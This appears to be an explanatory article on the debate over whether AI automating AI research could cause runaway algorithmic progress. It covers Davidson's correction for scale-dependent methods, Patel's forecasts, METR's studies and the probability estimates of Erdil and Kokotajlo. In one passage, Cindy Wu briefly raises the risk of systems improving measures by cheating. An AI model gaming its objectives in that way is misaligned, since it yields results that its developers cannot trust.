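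Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though the number of runs at the largest scale has fallen. Josephson replies that an experiment on hundreds of H100s now counts as small for a leading laboratory, yet it is far beyond what independent researchers can afford and may be large enough to reveal which ideas will succeed.

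DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for the importance of both ideas and scale. Its Chinese developers, who had limited access to advanced chips, trained it in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. Clever methods made up for a shortage of hardware. But the most effective of them, such as mixtures of experts, work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a great deal of computing.

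In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepted that scale-dependent methods make runaway progress less likely but argued that the effect is probably small. His example uses invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. To predict progress with a fixed supply of chips, the company should compare the two sets of methods at the 2025 scale, where the gain might be only 2.5 times. Using the smaller figure lowers the return to research by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale used in models of acceleration.

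The correction is this small because Davidson compares each year's methods with the previous year's, which already include the transformer. He guesses that companies measure their progress roughly this way. The threefold yearly gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation may need a much larger correction, because it comes from Ho and colleagues' longer comparison, which includes the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs.

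### Patel's forecast and the replies to it

Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks they will then make so much progress in one year that AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where AI has been most successful at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check.

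The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that we have very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI laboratories mainly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and deep learning has needed little new theory.

The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen that attention would allow more parallel training and carry information across long texts. A persistent AI system with a wide knowledge of the literature might have put the pieces together sooner. Such a system might also have arrived at AlexNet sooner, since AlexNet combined old ideas with a few recent ones. If most breakthroughs are of this kind, automation could relieve the shortage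 of ideas that Sutskever describes.

Tests of AI systems on such work are less encouraging. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the evaluation organisation METR had AI systems look for ways to train a small language model faster. The systems found speedups cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. METR published the study in July 2026, and newer models may keep finding speedups for longer.

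In a reply to Patel's essay on the social network X, Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without cheating, and that this takes costly data. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that most improvements in public training text came from better filtering and from artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other subjects, so he expects AI to be able to do it too. His answer is stronger for text prediction than for skills people learn at work, for which measures are harder to define.

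There is direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speedup probably came from its use of AI. But this doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic had a fixed number of chips.

The main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is whether AI could make runaway progress on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years. He does not think the evidence shows that such progress would continue through many tenfold improvements before fizzling out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. He expects AI to automate AI research fully, more likely than not in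 2027, and thinks that faster research would then remove weaknesses such as the need for so much data. Epoch AI's reviewer is closer to Erdil, giving about a 15% chance that methods could become 100,000 times as efficient in a single year.

Leading laboratories could narrow this range with data they probably already have. Davidson asks them to publish how much computing power their newest methods save at the previous year's scale. This would show how much of their recent progress they could have made without buying more chips.
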